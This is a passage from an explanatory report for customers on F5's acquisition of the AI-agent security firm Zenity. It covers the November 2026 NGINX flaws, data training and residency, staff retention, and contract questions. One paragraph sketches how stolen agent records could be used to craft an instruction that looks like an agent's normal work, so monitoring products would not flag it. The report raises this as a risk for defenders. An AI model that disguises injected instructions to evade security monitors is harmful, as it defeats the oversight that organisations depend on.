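The NGINX flaws of November 2026 show how little time customers can have to respond. On 17 November, researchers disclosed five vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit (Otto, 2026, *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches*). F5 published its advisory the next day. It patched 22 vulnerabilities in all (Arghire, 2026, *F5 Patches Critical NGINX2Root Flaws as PoC Exploits Go Public*). A month earlier, NGINX had patched another five, three of them critical (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NGINX Patches 5 Security Flaws, Including 3 Rated Critical*).

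Some reports call the November flaws "high" severity and others call them "critical". Censys' *Nov 18 Advisory* (2026) explains that F5 scored each flaw 8.1 out of 10 under an older version of the industry's rating system and 9.2 under the newer one.

All five let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. *Critical vulnerabilities in Nginx* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' security team, CERT-EU, lists the conditions for exploiting each one. The easiest to exploit requires only that HTTP/2, a common version of the web's basic protocol, be switched on. Two others also require NGINX to forward requests to another server, as a proxy for agents' traffic does. CERT-EU knew of no real attacks when it published the advisory on 18 November.

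The attacker's code would run with the privileges of an NGINX worker process, the part of the program that handles requests. Otto reports that researchers combined one of the flaws with another in the operating system to take over the whole machine. An attacker who wanted agents' traffic might not need to take over the machine, because the worker process usually handles the decrypted requests.

Adding Zenity's data would make F5 a more attractive target for hackers. Zenity's records show which agents have broad access and what each one normally does. Someone who stole them could pick the agent with the most access and write an instruction that resembles its usual work, so neither company's product would flag it. Files stolen from F5 in 2025 included customer details, a small precedent for such a theft.

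None of this shows that F5's software is worse than its rivals'. NGINX handles traffic for about a third of websites, so researchers and attackers have good reason to study it. Any company that decrypts agents' traffic takes on a similar risk. Zenity customers can avoid adding an F5 proxy by staying with the standalone service, which is one reason to want that promise in writing.

Customers also need to know who installs the fixes. A company that runs its own NGINX or BIG-IP has to install them itself. F5 patches Distributed Cloud, but the customer's decrypted traffic then passes through F5's systems.

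### What would F5 do with the data?

Under the plan Otto describes, records of what a hospital's AI agents do could help train Zenity's models. The hospital might not want this, even with patients' names removed. It would need to know whether it could refuse and still get the full product.

The location of the data may change too. F5 promotes its AI Security Platform to organisations with strict rules about which country their data must stay in. But if F5 moved Zenity's records into its own systems, a European bank might have to repeat its legal review, even if the new arrangement were just as secure.

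### Will Zenity's staff stay?

Zenity has to update its product whenever Microsoft, Salesforce or OpenAI changes a platform, so customers depend on the engineers who know how the product connects to those platforms. Zenity's researchers also matter to customers. According to Faisal, Zenity Labs contributed the first attack techniques for agents to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

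F5 hasn't published how long Zenity's staff must work to earn their retention equity. The equity may do less to keep the founders, since the sale would make them rich. Customers may also wonder whether Zenity Labs will publish flaws in F5's products as readily as it has published flaws in Microsoft's.

### Questions to put in writing

KBY Technologies suggests that customers first list the agents their staff have built in Copilot Studio, Power Platform, Google Workspace and coding tools, along with each agent's owner. With that list, customers can ask about the connections they actually use.

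| Question for F5 or Zenity | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Until what date will you sell and support Zenity on its own, and will it get the same new features as the platform? | The reported promise has no end date and doesn't cover features |
| On which of our platforms can you block an action today, and how much notice will you give if that changes? | Microsoft controls the connection to Copilot Studio |
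| In which country will you keep our records, and can we refuse to let you train models on our traffic? | F5 plans to train Zenity's models on telemetry |
| How did you change access to customers' configuration files after the 2025 theft, and will Zenity's records have the same protection? | The stolen files included some customers' details |
| Who will patch the proxy, and how quickly? | Working exploits for the NGINX flaws were public by the time F5 published its advisory |
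| What is the most our price can rise at the next renewal, and must we buy other F5 products? | F5 expects Zenity's revenue to grow quickly |
| When will the combined product enforce one of our existing Zenity rules in F5's traffic, and can we leave if you miss that date? | F5 still has to join the two products |
| Who will maintain our integrations, and when does their retention equity run out? | The engineers could leave once they have earned it |

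F5 probably won't answer the last question for named employees, but it might commit to a minimum number of engineers for each integration. An account manager's email would be little help if F5 later changed its plans, so customers should get the most important answers into their contracts. The furniture shop's contract, for example, might let it cancel and get a refund if, for more than 30 days, Zenity can't block tool calls by the shop's order agent.
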